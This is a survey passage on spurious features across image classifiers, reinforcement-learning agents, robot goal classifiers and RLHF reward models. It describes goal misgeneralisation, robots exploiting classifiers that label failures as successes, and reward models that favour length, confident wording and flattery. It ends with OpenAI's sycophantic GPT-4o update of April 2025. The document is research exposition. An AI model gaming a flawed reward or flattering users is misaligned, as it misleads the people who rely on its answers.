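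### Why abstention can fail the worst group

The worst group has more than its share of mistakes, so one might expect abstention to help it most. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, which they also describe in a Stanford AI Lab post. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, a set of online comments to be classified by toxicity, and a set of chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs that doctors often treat with a drain.

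As the researchers raised the threshold, average accuracy rose reliably on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the comments and the X-rays, it sometimes fell and never rose by more than 10 points until the classifier was answering so rarely that the figures became noisy. On MultiNLI, it rose slowly and reached 80% only when the classifier abstained on nearly everything.

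Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence if its answer is correct and the negative of that confidence if the answer is wrong. A confident mistake has a large negative margin. Setting a confidence threshold removes the inputs whose margins are close to zero and keeps the confident answers, whether right or wrong.

Suppose confidence is a score that starts at zero and has no upper limit, and the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the accuracy of the answers that remain in three such groups, with the share of inputs answered in brackets.

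| No threshold | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (100%) | 99% (70%) | 99.9% (31%) |
| 60% (100%) | 68% (33%) | 77% (5%) |
| 40% (100%) | 32% (33%) | 23% (5%) |

In the last group, most answers are wrong and the mistakes tend to be more confident than the correct answers, so abstention makes accuracy worse. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other common distributions, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower. The CelebA result fits this rule, since Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on that dataset. Abstention does help the second group in the table, but raising its accuracy from 60% to 68% means declining two-thirds of the inputs.

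Monte Carlo dropout measures confidence by running a network several times with random neurons switched off and checking how much the answers vary. Like softmax confidence, it was too high on the worst groups' mistakes. Abstention worked better when Jones and colleagues first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate in every group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that abstention improves accuracy in every group if the scores satisfy sufficiency, meaning that inputs with the same score are equally likely to have a given label regardless of group. A classifier that relies on the background breaks this condition, because a prediction with the same score is probably right for a waterbird on water but probably wrong for one on land.

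Vision-language models show the same effect without any training on Waterbirds. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that score how well an image matches a description. They classified the birds using either two descriptions, "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", or the names of 200 species, which they sorted into the two classes. The table gives error rates for one of the models, OpenAI's CLIP.

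| Target share of pictures answered | Plain descriptions, all pictures | Plain descriptions, worst group | Species names, all pictures | Species names, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9% | 57.2% | 12.6% | 30.6% |
| 80% | 26.0% | 58.9% | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| 70% | 24.6% | 60.8% | 6.9% | 24.0% |

More abstention raised the worst group's error rate with plain descriptions and lowered it with species names. The other two models showed the same pattern, and every change was in the direction that the 50% rule predicts.

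Sahoo and colleagues also found that confidence tends to fall when bird and background conflict. With species names, the gap between the two classes' scores was larger for a matching picture than for a conflicting one in 69% to 75% of random pairs. When they pasted the same bird onto new backgrounds, switching between land and water changed this gap 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. These models therefore behave less extremely than the networks of Shah and colleagues, whose scores had the same distribution on conflicting images as on ordinary ones. But because confidence falls, a confidence threshold also rejects many correct answers about birds on unusual backgrounds. *SpurLens* (2025), which reports gaps on Waterbirds for multimodal language models, adds that some errors may occur because pasted pictures look unnatural.

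An overconfident classifier can also miss the examples it needs. In active learning, a classifier chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, usually those it is least sure of. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-feature linear classifier, much like the small cow and camel model, that is confident and wrong over large regions. It never selects points in those regions for labelling, although their labels would correct the boundary. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead average the classifier's uncertainty over all the pictures from each source, such as a country or a camera, and request labels for pictures from the sources with the highest average.

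### Spurious features in large vision-language models

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from a model's mistakes, whereas the studies above started from a feature that the researchers already suspected. Yang's team collected 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading feature might have caused. For example, a model might say that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in the sunshine. For each of the 194 accepted errors, the team generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

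They then tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025. The best model scored 37.9% on the 124 original images, where random guessing would score 40.7%. That comparison is harsh, because the images were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong, and other models may share its weaknesses. The generated images are a milder test, although the researchers filtered those too. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on generated images with the misleading feature and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

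Telling the models to watch for misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning on the generated images helped more. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of misleading feature absent from those images. But its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the same cues often lead to correct answers.

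SpuriVerse measures accuracy but not confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 ordinary questions about images. Confidence averaged 99.9% and was never below 90%, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct, so having the model abstain below a confidence threshold would have been useless. The method of computing confidence from short answers may have inflated it. High confidence on wrong answers also doesn't necessarily come from shortcuts. When *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted a vision-language model's confident mistakes by cause, the largest category was misperceived or invented visual details, and a smaller one was answers that followed prior expectations instead of the image.

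### When a stronger bias helps

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the bias in CLIP models. They measured the bias by dividing a model's sensitivity to low spatial frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones, so a higher ratio means a stronger bias. Low frequencies are an image's gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine details such as edges and texture. To measure sensitivity to a frequency band, they took pairs of images from different classes, gradually blended that band of the second image into the first, and recorded how much the model's scores changed.

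Replacing the network's ReLUs with smoother functions strengthened the bias. In a 50-layer CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, this raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.39. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, but fell from 41% to 27% on adversarially altered images.

The best strength of simplicity bias depended on the task and the architecture. When identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the two convolutional models did best with a slightly stronger bias than they started with, while a transformer did best with a slightly weaker one. Chang and colleagues suggest that these photographs require more fine detail than the tiny images in CIFAR-10.

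The new CIFAR-10 test set contained no deliberate conflicts between features, so the gain on it doesn't show how a stronger bias would affect the classification of a cow on sand. By this measure, the colour of a large background is a simple feature, and strengthening the bias might make a network rely on it more. Chang and colleagues did not test that, and they measured accuracy but not confidence.

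### Simplicity, frequency, size and pretraining

The backgrounds in Waterbirds may be simpler than the birds, but the groups also differ in size. Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land, and only 23% show any waterbird, so a network with no preference for simple rules could also do badly on waterbirds on land. *Mind the Tail* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7% just by changing how many pictures a training subset took from each group. Accuracy also depended on which pictures were chosen within the groups. With the same group sizes, difficult examples gave 52.2% and easy ones gave 64.0%.

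CelebA is even weaker evidence for simplicity bias. Hair colour, the intended feature, seems simpler than gender, since a network could detect it from a patch of pixels. But only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so when a man's hair colour is unclear, "dark" is usually the right guess. The low accuracy on blond men could result from this imbalance even if the network were biased towards the simpler feature.

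Prominence is another possible cause. In SpuriVerse, 37% of the cases involve a model attending to the most visually dominant object, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that larger features are more available. Another 33% involve objects that often appear together. In those cases, how often the objects appear together may matter more than how simple either one is.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) used a version of Waterbirds in which the bird and the background were completely correlated, so both predicted the training labels equally well. A vision-language model still reached a worst-group accuracy above 90% after a pretraining stage designed to make its features insensitive to the background. Its preference for the bird therefore came from pretraining rather than the labelled pictures. Earlier training can also lead a network to use the background by making backgrounds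 easy to extract, even if a rule based on the bird would be no more complex.

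## Reinforcement learning experiments on learned goals and success classifiers

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts a neural network so that its actions earn more. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Like an image classifier, a policy can rely on a spurious feature, and the agent may then navigate competently to the wrong place, for example. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new environment the agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what earned the reward.

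The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a level with the coin elsewhere is a conflicting input, like the cow on sand.

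An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible, and their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The ordinary agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain this gap. The paper also presents an agent called ACE that went back for the coin.

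Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In keys and chests, the agent spends keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had the reverse. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

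### How many conflicting levels training needs

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun, and larger shares reduced them further. Agents in the cheese maze needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. When the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway, so training does little to discourage that behavior.

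In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of conflicting levels from 0.001% to 10% in three simple grid games. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% to avoid goal misgeneralization in a cheese maze and in keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

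They also prove that rare conflicts may have no effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are conflicting. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policies training favours, which the proof does not model.

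Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents on levels where they had high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the procedure keeps training it on those levels. The most effective version calculated the best possible score exactly, and it prevented most of the failures in all three games even when only 0.001% of the original levels were conflicting. One version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The method also needs a correct reward on the conflicting levels. A learned reward function may not provide one, because it is most likely to be wrong on those levels.

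### Goals that change during training

An agent's apparent goal can change as it learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, and the trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The game never restarts. At first the agent rarely chopped anything, so getting better at chopping always raised its reward. This experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" as well as "chop sustainably". The agent then cut down every tree in most of its 256 copies of the game, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a variant where trees could not grow back from nothing, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. As with the robot and the lamp, the agent's own actions created the input on which the two goals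 conflicted.

In another of their games, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step games after the monsters were gone. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay between the goals "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step games saw enough monster-free play to behave correctly.

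Agents did not always correct their behaviour when their inputs contained evidence of failure. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When Rohin Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, although its inputs included the penalties. The language model Gopher made a comparable error when its prompt contained ten example dialogues, each about an expression with exactly two unknown variables. Given an expression with no unknowns, the model still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

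In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how early training affects later goals. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a new target. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in test mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some of the pairs, with one score per object, predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first target kept some of their value after the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

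A simplified version of their mathematical model reproduces both effects. In this version, an object's value is the value of its shape plus the value of its colour, and training raises both until the target is worth 3. If shape gains value twice as fast as colour, training on a red cross makes the cross shape worth 2 and red worth 1. If the next target is a red ring, red already contributes 1, so training adds the remaining 2, with 1.33 going to the ring shape and 0.67 to red. The cross shape is still worth 2. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another grow exponentially with the difference in value, so this agent would reach a blue cross about twice as often as a blue ring, even though its latest training was on a ring.

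The full model has 57 fitted parameters. After fitting it only to agents with one stage of training, Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version without the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

### Whether simplicity explains the choice of goal

The online post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* proposes that agents adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. "Go to the end of the level" should take fewer parameters to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so more settings of the weights should produce it. Valle Pérez and colleagues found this pattern for simple functions. The post offers only an intuition that it also holds for goals, without experiments, and one reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

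Langosco and colleagues also list simplicity as a possible cause, but they did not measure the complexity of the goals. Another cause they suggest, but did not test, is the frequency of feedback. An agent can collect keys more often than it can use them to open chests, so it may learn to value keys for themselves. This explanation fits the keys-and-chests result, where neither object is obviously simpler to recognise, but it fits CoinRun less well, because the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level at the same moment. In the mazes of Brown and Young, a target's shape and colour predict the same rewards at the same times, so frequency cannot explain why the agents relied more on shape.

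An agent may also learn a habit of action instead of a goal. In CoinRun training, the agent can succeed by moving right without locating the coin. To distinguish this habit from a goal of reaching the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so its policy was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall". But a habit of pressing one button can't explain the agent's behavior in the cheese maze, where it has to make many turns to reach the corner.

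The most detailed evidence concerns ease of perception. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because colour was simpler than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to investigate this preference. When the game shrank its images for the agent, the line disappeared about 50% of the time and the gem about 20%. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and most agents still strongly preferred the gem.

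When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now chose the line. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could therefore still detect a green line but not a red one. To check this explanation, the researchers removed the background textures and compared each agent's choices across tests. An agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the apparent preference for colour over shape was largely a preference for a particular channel.

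That choice was arbitrary, since the agents differed only in their random seeds. An ensemble of them would often disagree about the green line and the gem, which would reveal the conflict, but it would mostly agree on the gem over the red line. Small ensembles can also miss rare behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

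Brown and Young found a preference for shape, which is evidence against the idea that agents always favour colour because a single pixel reveals it. They attribute the result to their convolutional network, an architecture that earlier work had also found to favour shape. In Hermann and Lampinen's image networks, however, colour was easier to decode than shape. Together, the experiments suggest that agents tend to use the feature their network can extract most easily, which varies with the image format, the architecture and the earlier training. They do not establish that agents choose the goal with the shortest description.

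### What the agents reveal about learned reward functions

All the game-playing agents above learned from a correct reward that the designers had programmed. The experiments therefore show policies extrapolating badly, but they do not directly show a learned reward function giving high scores to the wrong states. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) groups explicit reward models and goals implicit in a policy under one concept, internally represented goals. The two can still fail differently, because a policy that has learned to move right does not have to evaluate the state it reaches.

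The closest evidence comes from the CoinRun agent's critic, a network output used in training that predicts how much reward the agent will receive from the current state onwards. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the end wall, the prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it. So the policy and the critic had learned different spurious features from the same rewards.

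The critic gives states a numerical score, as a learned reward function does, but it predicts future reward under the current policy. In training, a reward soon followed states beside the end wall, so a high prediction there was correct whether the network recognised the coin or only the wall. The critic's output is also not a probability, so the test does not measure confidence. The agent also did not search for states with high predictions during the test, as a system maximising a learned reward would.

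### Goal classifiers and the states that fool them

Work on robots comes closer to that situation. A goal classifier learns from a user's images of success and from images of failure, and the logarithm of its output is the robot's reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a program that recognises, say, a properly draped tablecloth.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, warn that a robot can learn to reach unfamiliar states that such a classifier wrongly labels as successes. A fixed classifier can avoid this only if its failure examples cover the full range of possible states. In the cup and lamp example, they would need to include pictures of a lit lamp with no cup on the shelf.

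*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that collects those pictures automatically. The robot acts under its current policy, and the states it visits become examples of failure. The classifier trains on these alongside the user's examples of success, the policy trains on the classifier's new scores, and the cycle repeats. If the robot switches on the lamp without moving the cup, the classifier gets examples of failure with the lamp on, which train it not to rely on the lamp.

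As the robot improves, its successes are also labeled as failures in the data. VICE accounts for this by writing the classifier's output as p/(p + π), where p is the learned estimate of success and π is the probability the policy gave to its action. A state the robot often reaches can therefore have a high p even if the classifier's output is only 50%.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from random actions, and with a reward based on the true position of the goal. The table gives the final distance from the goal when the agent had to reach it at least once.

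| Task | Examples of success | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged walker | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The walker started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it finished farther away than it began. VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks. The true signal was zero outside the goal region, while the score from VICE's classifier could rise as the agent approached. Part of VICE's advantage over a fixed classifier may therefore come from better guidance rather than from removing false successes.

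VICE needs many examples of success, and in its original form it needs millions of steps of practice, which is impractical on a real robot. VICE also labels a success as a failure if it looks different from the user's examples. If every example shows a lit lamp and the robot puts the cup on the shelf in the dark, VICE labels this a failure, and the classifier learns to require a lit lamp as well as a cup on the shelf. The classifier then accepts fewer situations as successes, but it doesn't learn which feature the designer intended.

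Singh and colleagues reduced these demands by reusing old experience and asking a person about a few states. They chose the states that the classifier scored highest, because a maximiser does harm by finding states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Choosing the states about which the classifier was least certain worked poorly. Asking about high-scoring states also avoids the problem that Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues describe, in which a classifier never receives labels where it is confidently wrong.

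They tested the method on a real robot arm, starting with 80 success images per task and asking 25 to 75 questions. Training took one and a half to four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
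| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed on every task, but success rates alone do not show how often the robot found a false success and how often it received too little guidance. In simulation, agents with the true success signal also failed in most runs of the harder tasks.

Retraining the classifier on states the policy visits corrects its errors only in those states. If another system later searches a wider range of states, or the room changes, the classifier may still label failures as successes in states the robot never encountered.

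### Refitting with both labels

An ordinary goal classifier can also be too confident that a state is a failure. It may put a sharp boundary anywhere between the user's examples and the states visited so far, so that promising states on the way to the goal score almost zero. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, address this by checking how easily the classifier could accept either label for a state. The calculation has three steps:

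1. Add the state to the training data with the label "success", refit the classifier, and record the probability it now gives to success.
2. Return to the original data, add the state with the label "failure", refit, and record the probability of failure.
3. Divide the probability from step 1 by the sum of the two probabilities.

If both fits reach 0.9, the data are compatible with either label, and the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. For a state that closely resembles known failures, the fits might reach only 0.2 for success but 0.95 for failure, which gives a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

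Li and colleagues prove that if the classifier doesn't generalise between states, a state that appears G times among the successes and N times among the robot's visits scores (G + 1)/(N + G + 2). A state in neither set scores 0.5. After eight visits and no examples of success, the score falls to 0.1.

In principle, refitting could also reveal the conflict between the cup and the lamp. Suppose the lamp is lit and there is no cup on the shelf. A network refitted with this state labelled a success can rely on the lamp, and one refitted with it labelled a failure can rely on the cup. Since either label can be fitted, the score should be near 0.5, compared with 98% from the earlier model with weights of 4 and 8. This only works if refitting can change which feature the network uses. But a very flexible network could memorise either label even for a familiar state, and every score would drift towards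 0.5.

Refitting a network twice for every state is too slow to be practical. MURAL therefore uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new data. MURAL trains the network on the existing states, each with both possible labels, until a single step of gradient descent gives a good approximation to a full refit.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged walker and a robotic hand. It generally learned faster than VICE and the other methods they tried, and often reached better final results. In one comparison, VICE rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal and left the agent stuck, while MURAL drew it towards unvisited states and around an obstacle. The classifiers received either the full simulation state or the object's position rather than camera images, so they had little opportunity to rely on a misleading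 visual feature such as a lamp.

MURAL's uncertainty rewards exploration. An unseen state scores 0.5, well above a familiar failure, so the agent goes there, and the score falls if the visits bring no success. In the formula that treats each state separately, a real success that appears 50 times among the examples and 50 times among the visits also scores 0.5. Giving unseen states such a high score is useful while the robot is still exploring and the classifier keeps retraining. But if a designer froze the scores and gave them to another system to maximise, unseen states would be rewarded as highly as that success.

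## Reward models used to train language models

A reward model for a language model has to score any response to any request, whereas a robot's goal classifier judges one kind of success. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats a reward model's reliance on length, tone or flattery as the same problem as an image classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

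### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If response A has the score r<sub>A</sub> and response B has the score r<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

This is softmax with two labels, so only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the choices people made.

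*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Developers take a fine-tuned language model, keep its layers to extract features from the request and the response, and add a final layer that produces the score. This layer is typically linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the features. If a feature grows with length and has a positive weight, every extra paragraph raises the score by the same amount, and the linear layer sets no limit. The comparisons used for training don't set a limit either, because they record only which response people preferred. Normalisation before the final layer can cap the score, but perhaps only far above the scores of good answers.

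Length can outweigh a factual error in a reward model's score. Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred response is correct and 300 words longer than the other, which contains an error. If the model measures length in hundreds of words, the responses always differ by 1 in correctness and 3 in length, the same numbers as in the cow-on-grass example. The Bradley-Terry formula applied to these differences is logistic regression, so gradient descent from zero again gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3. When the model reaches 99% confidence on the training pairs, correctness adds 0.46 points to a response's score and every 100 words add 1.38. The table compares a correct response with a longer, wrong one.

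| Extra words in the wrong response | Its lead over the correct response | Predicted chance that people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 72% |
| 300 | 3.7 | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 13.3 | over 99.99% |

About 33 extra words are enough to cancel the error. As in the cow and camel example, weights of 4.6 and 0 would have fitted the training pairs equally well, and which weights training produces depends on the units. In a real reward model, the underlying language model determines how strong each feature is, so the result depends partly on that model's earlier training.

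### Shortcuts in reward models

Early work focused on response length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that people's choices in comparison datasets correlated with length. Developers have since tried to remove this preference from their training data, and some reward models now wrongly favor shorter responses.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer and a correct one, both usually under 200 words, then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance on the original answers, but much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer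 models also relied on length, but they preferred the correct answer less often when it was long.

All five models also tended to score the same wrong answer higher without a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" at the start. Adding such a hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained to maximise such a score is rewarded for sounding sure whether or not it is likely to be right.

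RM-Bench is a set of test comparisons that vary in style. Its hard pairs are conflicting inputs, because surface style tends to favour the worse response. Ye and colleagues list results for 13 reward models, including their own. All 13 chose the better response in at least 80% of the easy pairs, but ten did so in less than 50% of the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model from the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. The reward model scored 91.3% on the easy pairs and 41.3% on the hard ones.

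Liu and colleagues then looked for the training comparisons that encouraged this reliance on style. They edited the preferred response's formatting, wordiness or tone while trying to keep its content, and measured how much its score lead over the other response changed. Giving less weight to comparisons whose leads changed a lot raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 50.0%, with almost no loss on the easy ones. This required updating the weights throughout training. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs dropped to 38.5%. They conclude that the reliance on style develops while the reward model trains, so an early check can't identify the comparisons responsible.

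Other cues are even more superficial. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question.

These studies have to infer how well a cue predicted the preferred response in the training data, but Yang and colleagues planted a cue themselves. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared before 30% of both kinds, so it didn't help identify the better response. An ordinary reward model trained with the phrase chose correctly in 59.2% of these pairs, compared with 70.6% for one trained without it. A model that always chose the response with the phrase when only one had it, and otherwise judged as well as the model trained without the phrase, would score about 62%. The phrase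 therefore seems to have overridden most of what the model had learned about quality.

The training data can explain that result without simplicity bias. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 94% of the time, so the phrase predicted the preference better than the reward model's ordinary judgement did. The training data therefore justified the confidence, as it did with the chest drains.

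### What people prefer and what they miss

A reward model may also favour long answers because the people who made the comparisons do. Suppose that people choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time when it is 100 words longer, and that the effect grows steadily with length. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices adds 0.41 points to a response's score for every 100 words. If people also recognise a factual error 95% of the time and otherwise choose the wrong response, correctness is worth 2.9 points, and about 730 extra words offset an error. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, correctness is worth 0.85 points, and about 210 extra words offset an error.

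Both reward models in this example predict people's choices perfectly. The preference for length is real, and the missed errors are label noise, which reduces the value of correctness without favouring length itself. A network with no simplicity bias would learn the same scores. Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds in its analysis that the learned reward will favour agreement with the user if raters do, even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them.

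Showing people and reward models the same pairs of responses is one way to separate the network's contribution from people's preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

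The reward models and people both favoured lists, and they disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, in about 50% of pairs, whereas the commercial judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. The reward models' preference for lists and flattery could therefore come directly from human choices, but their preference for jargon needs another explanation.

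Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The jargon may have often accompanied better content. A reward model could then have learned to value the jargon itself, even though people did not prefer it when the content was the same. Simplicity bias could contribute, since a few technical words are probably easier to detect than a good explanation, but the researchers did not compare how easily networks learn the two.

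A reward model can also choose jargon almost every time without being confident in that choice. A choice rate of 54.4% justifies a lead of 0.18 points. A reward model that gave exactly this lead would choose the jargon in every pair where nothing else differed, but would give it only a 54% probability of being preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues recorded which response scored higher, so their results don't show whether the leads were too large. A small lead can still affect a language model that maximises the score, especially if adding more jargon raises the score further.

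Fein and colleagues provide a rough measure of a bias's simplicity. They average a reward model's internal features over responses that have some property, such as extra length, and subtract the average over responses that lack it. This gives a direction, and they remove each response's component along it before the final layer computes the score. They call a bias low-complexity if this largely corrects it. The method worked for biases related to length, hedged wording and the position of an answer in a list, but did not work well for sycophancy or for the reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models.

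Length is a simple shortcut by this measure, but sycophancy is not. The measure describes how a trained reward model represents a property, but it does not show whether a more complex rule would have fitted the comparisons equally well. Sycophancy might also seem complex only because agreeing with the user is sometimes correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that a change to the reward signals may have made ChatGPT more sycophantic. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

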